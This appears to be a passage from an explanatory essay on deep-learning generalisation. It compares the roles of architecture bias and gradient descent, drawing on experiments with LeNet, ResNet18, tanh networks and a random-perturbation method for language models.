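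Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a problem with the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn from an unusually wide range (−1 to 1). Weights that large produce extreme outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient become tiny and training practically stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets with starting weights from this range on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard, smaller range of starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check stayed about the same, because changing the scale of the weights doesn't change a ReLU network's answers.

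So gradient descent does contribute something here, but how much depends on the measure. Guessing would get half the images right, and random sampling provides about 70% of the improvement from that 50% to gradient descent's 96.3%. However, random sampling makes 17.2 errors per 100 images, while gradient descent makes only 3.7. The 70% is a reasonable figure to emphasise when asking why networks generalise at all, but the errors matter more to anyone who has to use the classifier.

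Peleg and Hein attribute the improvement to larger *margins*. A network has a large margin on an image if the image would have to change a lot before the network's answer changed. Gradient descent can keep enlarging the margins after the last training error has gone, because the loss keeps falling as the network's answers become more decisive. When Peleg and Hein ran gradient descent on networks found by guess-and-check, almost all of the networks improved on the test images, even though they already made no training errors.

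The path gradient descent takes seems to matter in addition to the loss it reaches, although this result alone might suggest that the loss explains the difference and that choosing the random networks with the largest margins would work as well. Peleg and Hein also stopped gradient descent after a single pass through the data, when its networks had rescaled losses similar to those from guess-and-check. At the same rescaled loss, the networks from gradient descent were still more accurate.

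### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. They reasoned that if size affects the results of both gradient descent and guess-and-check, the effect must come from the architecture, and if it affects only those of gradient descent, the effect must come from the optimizer. They used LeNet and two other architectures, with training sets of up to 32 images of digits or 24 photographs.

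Making the layers wider improved gradient descent but left guess-and-check mostly unchanged. Random wide networks were also no more likely than narrow ones to fit the training images. Making the networks deeper always made guess-and-check worse, while gradient descent either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from the optimizer and the harm from depth comes from the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do very well with plenty of data.

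In matrix factorization, a simplified setting that theorists often use in place of a full network, there is a proof that guess-and-check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases. Theoretical results differ between kinds of network, so it would be unwise to extend either finding to all of them.

The narrowest LeNet shows that a network may fail to learn a good function that it can easily express. When Peleg and Hein trained this network on 400 images, it fitted all of them and generalised well, so gradient descent can find good weights for it given that many images. Those weights would have fitted a training set of only a few images just as well, but with so few images gradient descent found worse ones. In this case neither the architecture nor the loss ruled out the better solution.

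### A bad place to start

Starting points can matter far more than they did for the LeNets. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) constructed bad starting points. They took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as birds and ships. They made several copies of each photograph, blanked out some of the pixels and gave every copy a random label. They then trained a network to memorise these labels and used the trained network as the starting point for ordinary training with the correct labels.

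The table gives the accuracy of one of their networks, ResNet18, on new photographs. In every case it classified nearly all of the training photographs correctly.

| Method of training on the correct labels | From a random start | After memorising random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
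| With shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With the copies and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

The random-sampling model can't account for the first row. The architecture and training data are the same in both columns, so *P(f)* and *fit(f)* are too, and the formula predicts the same results. The difference of almost 29 percentage points must come from the starting point. Relative to the weights' final size, plain gradient descent moved them only about a fifth as far from the bad start as from a random one. It seems to have changed them just enough to correct the labels.

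The penalty changes the loss by counting large weights against a setting, even if its answers are correct. The altered photographs change the data, so a function has to get them right as well. In biological terms, both change selection. Momentum changes neither the loss nor the data, but when training began from the bad start, adding momentum alone raised accuracy from 56.0% to 89.0%. It must have done so by taking the network along a different path.

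A defender of the random-sampling model could fairly reply that nobody trains networks this way, and that the model is about networks that start with random parameters. Liu and colleagues themselves note that networks trained from different random starts tend to generalise about equally well. Their experiment still shows that a setting's rarity among random networks doesn't make it hard for gradient descent to reach. The bad solutions also lay about as far from the original random starts as the good ones did.

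### Changing the architecture's bias

Researchers had observed that random networks tend to compute simple functions and that trained networks generalise. But the evidence for the architecture's role was limited until recently, because they had no good way to change the bias towards simple functions and see how generalisation changed. Mingard and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper by replacing ReLU with *tanh*, a smooth function that levels off for large positive and negative inputs. In deep tanh networks, the bias weakens as the random weights become more spread out, whereas in ReLU networks it hardly changes.

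They returned to functions of seven inputs, using networks with ten layers of 40 units. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. On simple functions, networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a standard deviation of 8. Both did badly on very complicated functions. A learner with no bias, which picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any task.

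Mingard and colleagues estimate that even random networks with a standard deviation of 8, which had the weaker bias, expressed the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. That bias wasn't enough because complicated functions are so numerous. If complexity is measured in bits, the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so there are about a million times as many functions at 60 bits as at 40. If each 60-bit function is also a million times rarer, the two groups are equally likely overall. But if each is only a thousand times rarer, random networks will compute 60-bit functions a thousand times as often as 40-bit ones. The researchers found that with a standard deviation of 1, the bias almost exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions.

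However, changing the spread of the weights alters both what random networks compute and where gradient descent starts. In Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks, a wide spread can harm training even when it doesn't change *P(f)*. So some of the extra errors might have come from the optimizer's path.

Mingard and colleagues answer this question well for the functions of seven inputs. They predicted how complex the learned functions would be by multiplying the random networks' probabilities by the chance of fitting the data, without simulating any training. The predictions captured the main trends in what gradient descent found, for both spreads of starting weights and for several amounts of data. The evidence for images is weaker, because the researchers couldn't calculate the chance of fitting for networks of that size. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs also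 generalised worse when their starting weights were more spread out, but the optimizer's path could explain part of that decline.

Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why networks with so many parameters generalise at all from that of how to make a network that already generalises do better. They offer the architecture's bias as an answer to the first question and leave room for the optimizer in the second. On this division, the rise from 50% to 82.8% in Peleg and Hein's experiment belongs to the first question and the further rise to 96.3% belongs to the second. But the division fits the CIFAR-10 experiment less well, because a poor start lowered the network's accuracy by almost 29 points.

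### Larger networks

Guess-and-check is hopeless for large data sets, but mathematics can say something about what it would find. Madhow and Wang consider a large ReLU network of width *W* and depth *D*, and choose its parameters uniformly at random from all those, within a fixed range, that fit *n* training examples. Suppose that a small network of width *w* and depth *d* can compute the correct function. They prove that, with high probability, the large network's error rate is at most about

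*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* ÷ *n*

apart from constants and logarithms. Take a large network with ten layers of 1,000 units, and suppose that a network with three layers of ten units would be enough for the task. The product on top is then 300,000. Ignoring the constants and logarithms, three million examples would limit the error to about 10%, although the network has more than nine million weights and could fit a great many wrong functions to the same data.

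The result holds in a weaker form when some training labels are wrong. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the random network has to fit those too, the error bound becomes roughly *W* × ε for a suitable number of examples. In a network 1,000 units wide, this guarantees nothing once more than about one label in 1,000 is wrong, though the true error may be much lower than the bound. The theorem describes random sampling and doesn't show that gradient descent would find the same functions.

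The case that the architecture's bias is nearly sufficient is therefore strongest for small networks learning functions of a few inputs, and for wide, fairly shallow networks on easy two-class tasks with thousands of examples. When LeNet learns from only 16 images, the architecture accounts for much of the accuracy, but the optimizer removes most of the remaining errors. Experiments on deep image networks such as ResNet18 show that the starting point and the optimizer can make a large difference, and nobody has been able to sample random networks that fit the same data.

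Random guessing has recently become practical for some language models, though only after ordinary training. *Iterative RandOpt* describes a method that starts with a trained model, OLMo-3-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The method adds random noise to the model's weights many times, keeps the altered models that do best on a task and combines their answers by majority vote. It then trains a single model to reproduce the combined answers and repeats the cycle. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the method scored 92.9%, higher than two widely used reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, with the same amount of computing.

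For this to work, settings that do well on the task must be fairly common near the trained model's weights. This resembles the volume hypothesis, except that the guesses cover only a small neighbourhood, which the model reached through earlier training on a huge amount of text. Guesses centred on untrained weights would almost never produce a model that could read the problems, let alone solve them. The earlier training determines which abilities a random change to the weights can produce, much as an RNA population's history determines which new shapes a single mutation can produce.

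Mingard and colleagues similarly concede in their 2025 paper that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer introduces, beyond the simplicity bias of random networks. They think gradient descent probably enables *feature learning*, in which a network's inner layers come to represent useful properties of the data, such as the shapes in a photograph. Feature learning probably helps explain why neural networks do better than other methods on large data sets, and researchers are only beginning to understand how it works.
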